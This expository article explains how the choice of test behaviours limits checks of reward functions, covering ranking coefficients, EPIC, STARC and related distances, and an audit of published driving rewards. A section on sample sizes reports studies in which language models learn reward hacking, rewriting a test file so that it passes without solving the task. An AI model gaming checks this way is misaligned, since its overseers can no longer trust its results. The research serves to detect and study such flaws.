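# Which Behaviours to Include When Checking a Reward Function Against Human Judgment

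## What a check of a reward function compares and what it can miss

A reward function is a rule that gives a numerical score to each step of what a computer system does. It is used in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, gradually shifting towards behaviour that gets a higher total score. Designers use the reward function to specify what they want. If it gives high scores to behaviour they do not want, training will tend to produce that behaviour instead, which is called reward hacking.

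Designers try to check a reward function before they rely on it. They ask a person to rank some behaviours, then compare that ranking with the reward function's. The comparison can only reveal disagreements about the ranked behaviours, so the choice of behaviours limits what the check can find.

### Trajectories, returns, policies and preferences

The agent is the system that learns. At each moment it is in some state (for a self-driving car, its position, its speed and the traffic around it) and takes an action, which leads to a new state and earns a reward. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one recorded run. For a language model, a trajectory is a prompt with the model's answer.

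The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives an example in which a car earns +1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash. A drive with four steps of progress and then a crash has a return of +3, so it ranks above staying parked, which has a return of 0. Many tasks also discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t before summing, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

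A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, and a rollout is a trajectory produced by running a policy. Since chance usually plays some part, one policy can produce many different trajectories. Its expected return is the average return over all of them, weighted by how often each occurs, and training is meant to raise this average.

Human judgment is usually collected as pairwise preferences. A person looks at two trajectories and says which is better, or that they are equally good. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people find this much easier than giving demonstrations, which are trajectories they produce themselves to show the task done well. The judge need not be good at the task. Developers of language models also use such preferences to train reward models, which are reward functions learned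 from data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, explain that the standard objective trains the model to score the preferred answer above the rejected one but does not fix the absolute level of the scores. A score of 7 from such a model therefore means little by itself, and a check has to look at the order in which the model ranks answers.

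### Training a policy and watching it

Most designers check a reward function by training an agent on it and looking at what the agent does. If they dislike the behaviour, they change the reward function and train again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

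In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) use the term "rollout method" for training a policy on the reward function and examining how it behaves. This has the large advantage of testing the behaviour that the reward function leads to in practice. However, it takes a lot of computation, because every check needs a full training run. It can also make a bad reward function look good, or a good one look bad because the learning algorithm failed to optimise it. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) also notes that when rollouts go wrong, it is often unclear whether the fault lies in the reward function or in the training.

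A bad reward function can also look good when judged by the behaviour of the agent trained on it. Gleave and colleagues give the case of an agent that can reach three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, while the reward function ranks A first, C second and B last. The trained agent goes to A, as the user wishes. But if A is out of reach once the agent is in use, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least. The original rollouts of the optimised policy do not reveal the disagreement about B and C because they never reach either state. Wulfe, Balakrishna and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that an optimised policy may not make all the transitions needed to measure how two reward functions differ.

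It is harder to say how often this matters in practice, but the one controlled study of experts gives cause for concern. Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could in a small grid world, choosing the algorithm, its settings and the reward function themselves. 53% wrote a reward function whose optimal policy departed significantly from what they intended, and 68% overfitted their reward function to their own choice of algorithm or settings.

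### Comparing rankings on a fixed set

The alternative needs no training. Someone assembles a fixed set of trajectories, a person ranks them, and a program ranks them by return and compares the two rankings. In the example of A, B and C, a test set with one trajectory to each state would expose the fault.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, condensed this comparison into a single number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which they tried out as an aid for people choosing between reward functions. It is Kendall's tau-b, a standard statistic for the agreement between two rankings:

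σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of concordant pairs, which the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q is the number of discordant pairs, which they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number that tie only for the person. Pairs that tie for both are not counted. The result ranges from −1, when every pair is discordant, to 1, when every pair is concordant.

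In the denominator, P + Q + X₀ is the number of pairs on which the person has a definite preference, and P + Q + Y₀ is the number to which the reward function assigns different returns. Without ties, both equal the total number of pairs, and the coefficient is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree. Ties lower the score. Suppose a reward function gives 1 for arriving and 0 for everything else, and is tested on a safe drive, a parked car and a crash. It agrees with a sensible person on two pairs and gives the parked car and the crash the same return, so P = 2, X₀ = 1, and the coefficient is 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82.

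Developers of language models more often report accuracy, the share of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. When no pairs are tied, the coefficient is twice the accuracy minus one. Liu and colleagues warn that accuracy may not match how well a reward model performs when developers use it to select answers or train a policy.

The check can also depend on the starting states in the test set. Designers often add a shaping term to a reward function to speed up learning. In its best-known form, the term adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step, where Φ assigns a value to every state, s is the state before the action and s′ the state after it. Over an endless trajectory these additions cancel, except for the value of the starting state. Two trajectories with the same start therefore shift by the same amount and keep their order. With different starts, the shaping term can reverse their order and change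 the result of the check, even though the best policy stays the same. Muslimani and colleagues prove that the coefficient is guaranteed to be unaffected by such shaping only if the two sides of each pair share the same distribution of starting states. For a language model, the natural equivalent is to compare two answers to the same prompt.

### Four ways to drive

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the coefficient with a toy driving task that also shows how much the score depends on the test set. A safe drive has a return of 10, a parked car 0, and a crash −50. They add a risky policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, so its expected return is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4.

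| Behaviour | Return | Place by return | Place for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe drive | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky policy, one crash in ten | 4 on average | 2 | 3 |
| Parked car | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The person's ranking is an assumption, though a mild one, because most people would leave the car parked rather than accept one crash in ten trips. Four behaviours make six pairs. The two rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on the order of the risky policy and the parked car, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. That result gives a designer reason to look further. The reward function is flawed because it gives driving a higher return than parking whenever the crash rate is below one in six, its indifference point.

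Removing the risky policy from the test set leaves three behaviours. All three pairs agree, so the coefficient is 1.0. Removing the parked car instead has the same effect, while removing only the safe drive leaves two agreements and one disagreement, for a coefficient of 0.33. The reward function is identical in every case, so a perfect coefficient here means only that the test set did not include both the parked car and the risky policy, the pair that reveals the disagreement.

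The risky policy is a distribution over trajectories, but a person who watches a single recording of it sees either a safe drive or a crash. The reward function correctly ranks the safe drive, the crash and the parked car against one another, so it would score 1.0 on a test set of individual recordings, however large. The disagreement appears only when someone asks about the risky policy as a whole.

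### How many comparisons it takes

Suppose a flaw shows up in a fraction p of the comparisons from some source of behaviour, and a checker draws n of these comparisons independently. The probability that none of them shows the flaw is (1 − p)^n. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing the flaw, the checker needs (1 − p)^n to be at most 0.05.

| Share of comparisons that show the flaw (p) | Comparisons needed for 95% detection |
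|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 5 |

If a rare flaw appears in a fraction p of comparisons, a person must judge about 3/p independent comparisons to have a 95% chance of seeing it, or about 300 for a flaw present in 1% of them. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), one person judged 148 pairs of video clips from a moon-landing game. If those pairs were independent draws, there would be a 23% chance that none of them showed a flaw present in 1% of comparisons. Ranking a few trajectories and counting all the pairs does not solve this problem. Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs, but if one trajectory in a hundred displays the flaw, there is an 89% chance that none of the twelve does.

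Detection in this sense means that one discordant pair appears in the sample. With 298 agreements and one disagreement, the coefficient is still 0.993, so a checker who reads only the score may miss the disagreement that the sample was large enough to find. Each discordant pair is worth examining individually.

The value of p depends on where the behaviour comes from as well as on the reward function. Training can raise it, because a policy that finds a high-scoring flaw is rewarded for repeating it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a puzzle in which a language model has to reach a target number by arithmetic. The reward comes from a test file that the model can also rewrite, so it can earn the reward without solving the puzzle. Since the arithmetic settles which solutions are right, the researchers could count every hack. They first trained models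 on worked examples, about 1.2% of which cheated, and then applied reinforcement learning. Hacking rates started near zero. For two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, they peaked at 80–90% during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. A checker needs 249 answers for a 95% chance of seeing a hack when the rate is 1.2%, but only one when it is 96%.

The rise does not occur in every model. Llama3.1-8B went through the same training and its hacking rate stayed near zero, and only two of the eight models that skipped the worked examples learned to hack. A checker also cannot use the hacking rate before training to predict when the rise will come. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding tasks and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack, which is p = 0.5 in the table above. Policies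 that hacked more at the start sometimes took substantially longer to reach the onset. The order of the training problems, the learning rate, the number of rollouts per problem and chance all affected when it occurred. Rollouts from early in training are therefore a poor substitute for later ones.

If the source never produces the behaviour that would reveal a flaw in the reward function, p is zero and a larger sample does not help. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help to regulate the flow among human drivers. Average speed looks like a sound reward because higher speeds go with shorter commutes under ordinary driving. When they trained a policy to maximise average speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became worse than under ordinary driving. A test set drawn from ordinary driving would have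 correctly supported the reward function for ordinary driving, but it would have missed this failure. They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy and blood-glucose control and in a language model trained on human feedback.

Gleave and colleagues measure the distance between two reward functions over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution. They prove a limit on how much return an agent can lose by optimising one reward function when the other is the true one. The limit is proportional to the distance times a factor K. For each transition, K times its probability in the coverage distribution must be at least the frequency with which the optimal policies make it. If an optimal policy makes a transition half the time at a given step and the coverage distribution includes it once in a thousand, K is at least 500, and a small measured distance guarantees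 little. If the coverage distribution leaves that transition out, no K is large enough and the theorem gives no guarantee.

### Where the behaviours can come from

The behaviours used to check a reward function come from six main sources, and many test sets combine them. Rollouts from an agent that acts at random are the easiest to produce, and Gleave and colleagues used them to cover a broad range of transitions without assuming anything about the task. Demonstrations show successful behaviour, so they contain few of the failures that a reward function might overrate. On-policy rollouts come from the policy being trained on the reward function under test, so they include whatever flaws that policy has learned to exploit so far. Rollouts from other policies add variety. Muslimani and colleagues took theirs from agents partly trained on different reward functions, so that the set would include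 bad, middling and good behaviour. A person or a program can also invent trajectories that no agent has acted out, which makes it possible to include a car leaving the road without causing it to happen. Adversarial search starts from the reward function and looks for trajectories that score high but that a person would rank low.

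## A maze task where random and expert behaviour both hide a flaw

Gleave and colleagues wrote a reward function with a serious flaw that neither random rollouts nor demonstrations reveal, though both are natural sources for a test set. They knew the true reward function, so they could measure how far each source misled the check.

### The maze and its reward functions

PointMaze is a physics simulation in which an agent has to move around a wall to reach a goal. The flawed reward function, Mirage, equals the true one except near one spot, where it gives a larger reward than at the true goal. That spot is far from the agent, on the other side of the wall. An agent trained on Mirage therefore gets the most reward by staying at that spot instead of the goal.

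Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage to defeat their own method. They compared it with four reward functions they had learned from data. Regress is a neural network trained directly on true reward values, and Pref was trained on comparisons between short trajectories. The other two came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns a reward function from expert demonstrations. One scores only states, and the other scores states and actions. A program with access to the true reward supplied all the training data, so the data contained no human error.

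They then collected test behaviour in three ways. A random agent chose every action uniformly at random. An expert policy, trained on the true reward, headed for the goal. A mixture switched between the two with a probability of 5% at each step, so it followed each for 20 steps at a time on average.

### How EPIC compares two reward functions

They compared each reward function with the true one using their own measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). EPIC works on single transitions from a state s, by an action a, to the next state s′. A coverage distribution sets how much weight each transition gets, and in PointMaze it came from the rollouts.

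EPIC first removes potential shaping, the γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) term from the previous section, so that two reward functions that differ only in shaping are at distance zero. To do this, it converts each reward function R to a canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random, with S and S′ drawn independently. The averages in the brackets estimate how much Φ contributes at s and at s′, and adding them cancels that contribution.

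To see how the shaping cancels, suppose a reward function consists only of shaping, with Φ = 0 in a "low" state and Φ = 10 in a "high" state, γ = 0.9, and both states equally likely in the random draws. Moving from low to high gives a reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The average reward is 0.9 × 5 − 10 = −5.5 for transitions that start in the high state, 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 for those that start in the low state, and −0.5 over both. The canonical reward for moving from low to high is therefore 9 + 0.9 × (−5.5) − 4.5 − 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0, because the shaping is removed and the reward function contained nothing else.

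EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical reward functions over the coverage distribution and turns it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 if the two are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites. Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant doesn't change the distance, which is appropriate because it doesn't change the best policy either.

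In practice, a program estimates the averages and the correlation from samples. Gleave and colleagues used 32,768 samples for each and repeated the estimate with 30 random seeds. They also timed a quick version on a simpler task, where 25 comparisons took 17 seconds, and estimated that training policies on the same reward functions would take over four hours.

### What each source of behaviour revealed

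The table gives each reward function's EPIC distance from the true reward function, multiplied by 1,000. The last two columns give the true return of policies trained on each reward function, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward function | Random rollouts | Expert rollouts | Mixture | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
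| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regress | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Pref | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

On expert rollouts, Mirage's distance from the true reward is 0.05. Numerical error alone puts the true reward at the same distance from itself, so the expert rollouts don't reveal a flaw. On random rollouts, Mirage's distance is 17.0, about half that of Regress. Yet policies trained on Mirage have a return of −30.4, against −5.47 for Regress. A designer who chose whichever of the two was closer to the true reward would have chosen Mirage, the broken one, using either set of rollouts.

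The random-rollout figure for Mirage is also unstable. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.49 to 35.2, while the interval for Regress runs from 35.5 to 36.1. The Mirage interval is probably so wide because the random agent seldom reaches the mirage, so each estimate depends on how many visits its sample happens to include. Rare flaws like this are hard to detect even in a test set of tens of thousands of transitions.

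The mixture exposes the flaw. Mirage's distance rises to 397, close to that of the states-only AIRL reward, and its correlation with the true reward drops from above 0.999 on random rollouts to 0.68. The expert phases take the agent around the wall and the random phases move it away from the goal, so it reaches the mirage often enough to affect both measures.

The source made little difference for the four learned reward functions. Each one's distance varied by less than a factor of two across the three columns, and their order stayed the same. Their errors probably extend over much of the maze, so almost any test set includes some. Mirage's error is confined to one small area, so the choice of test set determines whether it is detected.

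Gleave and colleagues also tried four deliberately poor sources, and all of them put Mirage closer to the truth than Regress:

| Source of transitions | Regress | Mirage |
|---|---|---|
| Random agent shut in a tiny square away from the goal | 705 | 0.03 |
| Policy that heads for the corner opposite the goal | 206 | 0.05 |
| States and next states drawn independently of each other from a normal distribution | 398 | 0.06 |
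| States and next states from random rollouts, paired independently | 128 | 42.4 |

The policy that heads for the wrong corner illustrates that adding bad behaviour to a test set helps only if the reward function overrates that behaviour. Likewise, the mixture revealed this mirage because of where the mirage was, and would have missed one that neither phase led to.

### What the regret bound requires of a test set

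The regret bound explains why a tiny distance on expert rollouts offered so little protection. Regret is the true return that an agent loses by following the best policy for the tested reward function instead of the best policy for the true one. For a task with finitely many states and actions, Gleave and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖₂D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward. K is the coverage factor from the previous section. Formally, K must satisfy

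K × P_test(s, a, s′) ≥ P_policy(t, s, a, s′)

for every transition and every time step t. P_test is the transition's probability in the coverage distribution, and P_policy is the probability that the policy makes it at step t. The inequality has to hold both for the best policy under the true reward and for the best policy under the tested one. It gives coverage a precise meaning: a test set covers a policy well if a small K is enough.

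The proof first bounds how much one policy's return can differ between the two reward functions. At each step, the difference is at most the average gap between the rewards over the transitions that the policy makes. The designer has measured the average gap on the test set instead, and multiplying it by K gives an upper bound on the policy's average gap. Summing the discounted bounds over all steps gives the factor 1/(1 − γ). The factor of 16 is the product of 2 for comparing two policies, 2 from the definition of the distance, and 4 because removing the shaping can make a reward function up to four times as large.

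To see how K affects the bound on lost return, suppose all rewards lie between −1 and 1, ‖R‖₂ = 1 and γ = 0.99, so no policy can lose more than 200. Suppose also that the measured distance is 0.001 (1 on the scale of the tables) and that the trained policy ends up in one spot, repeating the same transition at every step. The bound is then 1.6K, and K is at least 1 divided by that transition's weight in the test set.

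| Weight of the transition in the test set | Smallest possible K | Bound on the lost return |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 1/10 | 10 | 16 |
| 1/100 | 100 | 160 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| 0 | None | None |

The bound reaches 200 when the weight falls to 1/125. At that weight or any smaller one, it rules nothing out. The measured distance is the same in every row.

Expert rollouts cover the best policy for the true reward almost by definition. They barely cover a policy that heads for the mirage, so K is enormous even though the distance measured on them is tiny.

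Giving every conceivable transition the same weight guarantees a finite K, but K can be as high as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 40,000 for a 10 × 10 grid with four actions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) points out that an agent moving one square at a time in such a grid can make fewer than 400 transitions. Giving the same weight only to those transitions would bring K below 400. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions.

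PointMaze has continuous positions, so the finite bound does not apply to it directly. The continuous bound needs a limit on how sharply rewards can change between neighbouring transitions. Without that limit, a reward function could be wrong only on the exact path the trained policy takes, and random samples would never land on the error. The continuous bound also includes a term for how far the policy's transitions lie from those in the test set.

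### What watching a trained policy would have shown

Training a policy on Mirage exposes the flaw, as the return of −30.4 shows. But the rollout method fails to expose other faults. In the previous section's example of A, B and C, the agent behaves well until A is out of reach.

Gleave and colleagues give a similar case with two reward functions, Path and Cliff, for a 3 × 3 grid. If every move goes where the agent intends, both have the same best policy. If the agent is likely to slip, the best policy for Cliff is to walk along the top row instead of the middle one, taking a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of falling off a cliff, which carries a penalty of 4. A designer who watched trained agents only in the grid without slipping could conclude that the two reward functions were equivalent.

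The EPIC distance between Path and Cliff is 0.27. The coverage distribution in this example gave equal weight to every action in every state, so it included moves that neither trained agent would make. Two other reward functions for the same grid look quite different but have an EPIC distance of 0, because one is a rescaled and shaped version of the other.

Rollouts can also mislead in another way, as the two AIRL reward functions show. AIRL trains a policy, called the generator, alongside the reward function. In the original maze, the generators had returns of −5.43 and −5.05, about the same as policies trained on the true reward. Someone who watched only the generators would have approved both reward functions. But policies trained from scratch on the finished reward functions had returns of −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues infer that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions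 that the generator made but not on those that a new policy makes as it learns. A test set of generator rollouts would therefore have left out the transitions where the rewards were wrong.

Both AIRL rewards had a large EPIC distance from the true reward on all three sources of behaviour. The distances were computed only in the original maze, but the reward functions with small distances there still produced good policies after the wall had moved. This is EPIC's main advantage over watching one trained policy in one environment.

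### From a known reward to human judgment

In PointMaze the true reward stands in for human judgment, but it gives more information than people could. EPIC requires a numerical true reward for each transition, including the artificial transitions it uses to remove shaping. People can rank a few trajectories, but they cannot supply thousands of such numbers consistently.

Gleave and colleagues also tested a simpler measure, which correlates the returns of whole episodes under the two reward functions. This is closer to asking people to rank trajectories. On random rollouts, Mirage's distance was 35.3, compared with 9.99 for Regress and 24.9 for Pref, again multiplied by 1,000. Mirage therefore ranked behind both sound reward functions, but only slightly behind Pref and far ahead of the AIRL rewards, at 549 and 803, although it led to equally bad policies. On expert rollouts, Mirage's distance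 was below 0.01.

The estimate for random rollouts used 131,072 episodes, each with an exact true return. A person comparing a hundred or so pairs would be much less likely to notice the problem. Whole-episode returns also bring back the difficulty with varied starting states, which let shaping push this measure towards either end of its range.

A designer can bring in human judgment by training a proxy reward function on a large set of human data and then comparing other reward functions with the proxy. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward function, any reward function within 0.03 of the proxy is within 0.08 of the true one. The designer collects the human data once and can use it to test many reward functions.

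The hard part is establishing that the proxy is within 0.05 of the truth. That distance also depends on a coverage distribution, and if the human data contain nothing near the mirage, the proxy may be wrong there without anyone knowing. Gleave and colleagues suggest that where no true reward is available, designers could look for clusters of similar reward models, reasoning that several methods are more likely to agree on a correct answer. Such agreement is weaker evidence if the models learned from the same behaviours, since they may share the same gaps.

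### When the distance itself misleads

EPIC is not fully reliable even with good coverage. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proves that two reward functions can be very close under EPIC even though the best policy for one is the worst for the other. Gleave is also an author of this paper.

The argument relies on a kind of reward that affects no decision. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent left or right after every action, and two reward functions both give +100 for landing on the left and −100 for landing on the right. The agent cannot influence the toss, so this part of the reward makes no policy better than another. One reward function also gives +1 for pressing a button and −1 for leaving it alone, while the other does the reverse, so their best policies are opposites.

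EPIC does not remove the ±100, because the ±100 is not potential shaping. If the coverage distribution gives equal weight to both landing places and both actions, the correlation is 9,999/10,001 and the distance is 0.01. On the scale of the PointMaze table, this distance is 10, which is smaller than Regress's distance on any source of behaviour.

The regret bound still holds here, but it is too loose to help because it grows with the size of the true reward, which is about 100, while the agent's choices can change the reward by only 2 per step. Skalse and colleagues argue that a useful bound should compare the lost return with the range between the best and worst returns that any policy can achieve. They call a distance sound if a constant times the distance always bounds this relative loss. They prove that EPIC is not sound in any environment, and that it can give a positive distance between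 reward functions that rank all policies identically, so a large distance can be a false alarm.

Their own STARC metrics average each reward over the next states that an action can lead to, which removes the coin toss from the example. They prove that a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case loss in finite environments. In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.856 for a STARC metric and 0.778 for EPIC. So EPIC was informative in ordinary cases despite its theoretical fault, and the STARC metric was moderately better.

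STARC metrics are harder to estimate in large tasks. Skalse and colleagues compared a reward function for a simulated robot arm with a shaped version of itself. The distance should have been 0, but their estimate was about 0.90. For the exact opposite of the reward function, the estimate was 1.71. The order was right, but a single estimate means little without others to compare it with. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that computing the value functions these metrics rely on can take about as much computation as training a policy, which direct comparison was supposed to avoid. In large tasks a designer also has to estimate a STARC distance from sampled transitions, so the estimate can miss an error in transitions that were not sampled.

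Another problem is that EPIC removes shaping by pairing each state with independently drawn next states, many of which are physically impossible to reach from it. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward function isn't trained on such transitions, so its output for them is likely to be arbitrary, and EPIC uses that output to compute the distance.

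One PointMaze test set consisted of impossible transitions, made by drawing states and next states independently from a normal distribution. On this set, the distance of Regress rose from about 36 to 398. Mirage, which copies the true reward on both possible and impossible transitions, had a distance of 0.06.

The remedy proposed in the same paper, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws the next states from a model of how the environment behaves. In simulations of multi-agent navigation and a robot arm, DARD was better than EPIC at predicting how well policies trained on learned reward functions would perform. However, it assumes the environment will behave the same way when the reward function is used. Gleave and colleagues deliberately included impossible transitions because some might become possible in another environment. DARD also has no proven regret bound, and Skalse and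 colleagues show that some impossible transitions can still influence it.

Small samples cause a related distortion. If a designer has only recorded transitions and their rewards, most of the state pairs that EPIC needs are missing. The shaping cancels only if the averages for different states use the same mix of next states. In a sparse dataset, each state has its own small set of recorded next states, so part of the shaping remains and can make equivalent reward functions look different.

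Nyanhongo and colleagues developed the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, which adds further averages to the canonical form to reduce this error. They tested it in domains ranging from grid worlds to the strategy game StarCraft II. It was better than earlier distances at identifying whether reward functions came from the same agent. The method makes better use of the transitions in a dataset, but it cannot be used to learn how a reward function treats behaviour that the dataset lacks.

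### Ranking policies without the true reward

All these distances need a reference reward function. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, by Wang, Ou and colleagues, instead uses pairs of trajectories in which people or a program have marked the better one. Its score, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), requires neither the true reward nor reinforcement learning on the reward function under test.

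The method assumes that the preferred trajectories all come from one expert policy and the rejected ones all come from one worse policy. It trains a policy to imitate the rejected trajectories and uses the preferred ones to estimate how good each action would be if the expert took over afterwards. It then improves the imitation step by step, making actions more likely when that estimate is high. If the estimate is exact, each step is guaranteed to produce a better policy, so the method yields a ranked series from the rejected behaviour up to the expert's. The method tests a reward function by running each policy, ranking the policies by their return under that function, and measuring the rank correlation with the known order.

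Wang and colleagues compared PPAC with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which they computed from the original pairs alone. They altered reward functions by adding a bonus for an irrelevant second goal. In a grid world, this goal was a distracting square, and in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, it was keeping the body at a certain height.

| Reward function | Alignment coefficient, both tasks | PPAC, grid world | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
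|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The original pairs always compared a fully trained policy with a half-trained one. Both altered reward functions still ranked the fully trained policy higher, so the alignment coefficient was perfect. The intermediate policies give PPAC closer comparisons, and the reward function with the bonus ranks some of these in the wrong order. A STARC estimate did worse in one respect, although it used the true reward. In HalfCheetah, it placed the harmless shaped version further from the true reward (0.67) than the version with a small bonus (0.25).

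The result shows the value of adding intermediate behaviour to a test set that contains only good and mediocre runs. However, the policies in the series all lie between the rejected behaviour and the expert's, and none is trained on the reward function being tested. If none came near a mirage, PPAC could remain close to 1, just as the expert rollouts kept EPIC close to 0. Wang and colleagues say that a high score certifies a reward function only for behaviour that the supplied trajectories cover. They add that with few trajectories, the estimate of the expert's action values becomes unreliable and each policy is no longer guaranteed to improve on the last.

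## Driving trips and short clips that people can rank with confidence

A designer can write down a few trips whose order nobody would dispute and work out their returns by hand, without collecting test behaviour from an agent. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) did this for reward functions from published research on self-driving cars. Using three imagined trips, they found fault with all nine reward functions they could test.

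### An audit of published driving rewards

The audit covered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. These included every such paper the team had found at a leading robotics or machine-learning venue when the survey began, plus some from respected venues that specialise in driving. The team arbitrarily chose ten for close study. Only one of the ten fully specified its task, so the team wrote to the researchers for missing details. Collisions appeared impossible in one of the ten tasks, which left nine reward functions.

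The three trips were a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination, a car that stays parked, and a drive that arrives. Without surveying anyone, Knox and colleagues presumed that any appropriate group of stakeholders would rank a crash below staying parked, and they put arriving first. They estimated each trip's return from the reward formula rather than by simulation, generally assuming that the car's driving earned the maximum reward until any crash.

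| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| CARLA driving simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Racing video game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| City driving with steering commands | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Highway with overtaking | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
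| City driving with planned manoeuvres | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
| City driving along a set path | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |

(The audit's appendix prints −515.71 for the crash in a crowd, which leaves out the term for the car's speed. The table gives the value that follows from the formula and fits the audit's later results.)

Seven of the nine reward functions give the crash a higher return than the parked car. The team says real-world safety standards should not apply to one of the seven, which comes from a racing game. They did not calculate returns for the nine papers outside the close study, but expected a similar proportion to fail.

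All nine functions rank arriving above crashing, so a test set of only good drives and crashes would have passed every one of them. Adding the parked car exposes the fault. The original researchers may have missed it for the same reason. All eight teams that described their design process tuned the reward function by trial and error, watching what trained agents did. If an agent learns to drive well, nothing prompts its designers to check how the reward function ranks a crash against not driving.

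The fault arises because rewards for driving accumulate throughout a trip, while the penalty for a crash applies only once. The CARLA function gives one point per metre of progress and deducts about two points for a crash. All seven functions that failed contain shaping terms, which reward a way of driving, such as keeping up speed or staying in the centre of the lane. The two that passed have no shaping terms; they deduct points for time and collisions, and one adds a point for arriving. This pattern fits the audit's advice to reward outcomes rather than methods, though nine functions are too few to establish a rule.

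The audit also describes how to build a test pair from a trained agent's behaviour. The designer takes a trajectory with an unwanted habit, changes it just enough to remove the habit, and compares the returns of the two versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward function probably encourages the habit.

### The crash rate at which driving and parking tie

The two remaining reward functions rank all three trips correctly, so the team tested how they trade off risk. If a car arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes, its expected return is pG(arrives) + (1 − p)G(crash), where G is the return of a trip. The indifference point is the value of p at which this equals the return of the parked car:

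p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(arrives) − G(crash))

The returns in the earlier driving example were 10, 0 and −50. Solving 10p − 50(1 − p) = 0 gives p = 50/60, or about 0.83, which corresponds to the limit of one crash in six trips.

For the intersection function p is 0.835, which is also about one crash in six trips. For the crowd function it is 0.962, or one crash in 26. To compare these figures with human driving, Knox and colleagues converted them into distances. At the indifference point there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, and the crashed car covers half its route, so

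distance per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the route

The routes are only about 20 and 40 metres long, which gives one collision per 0.11 km at the intersection and one per 1.02 km in the crowd.

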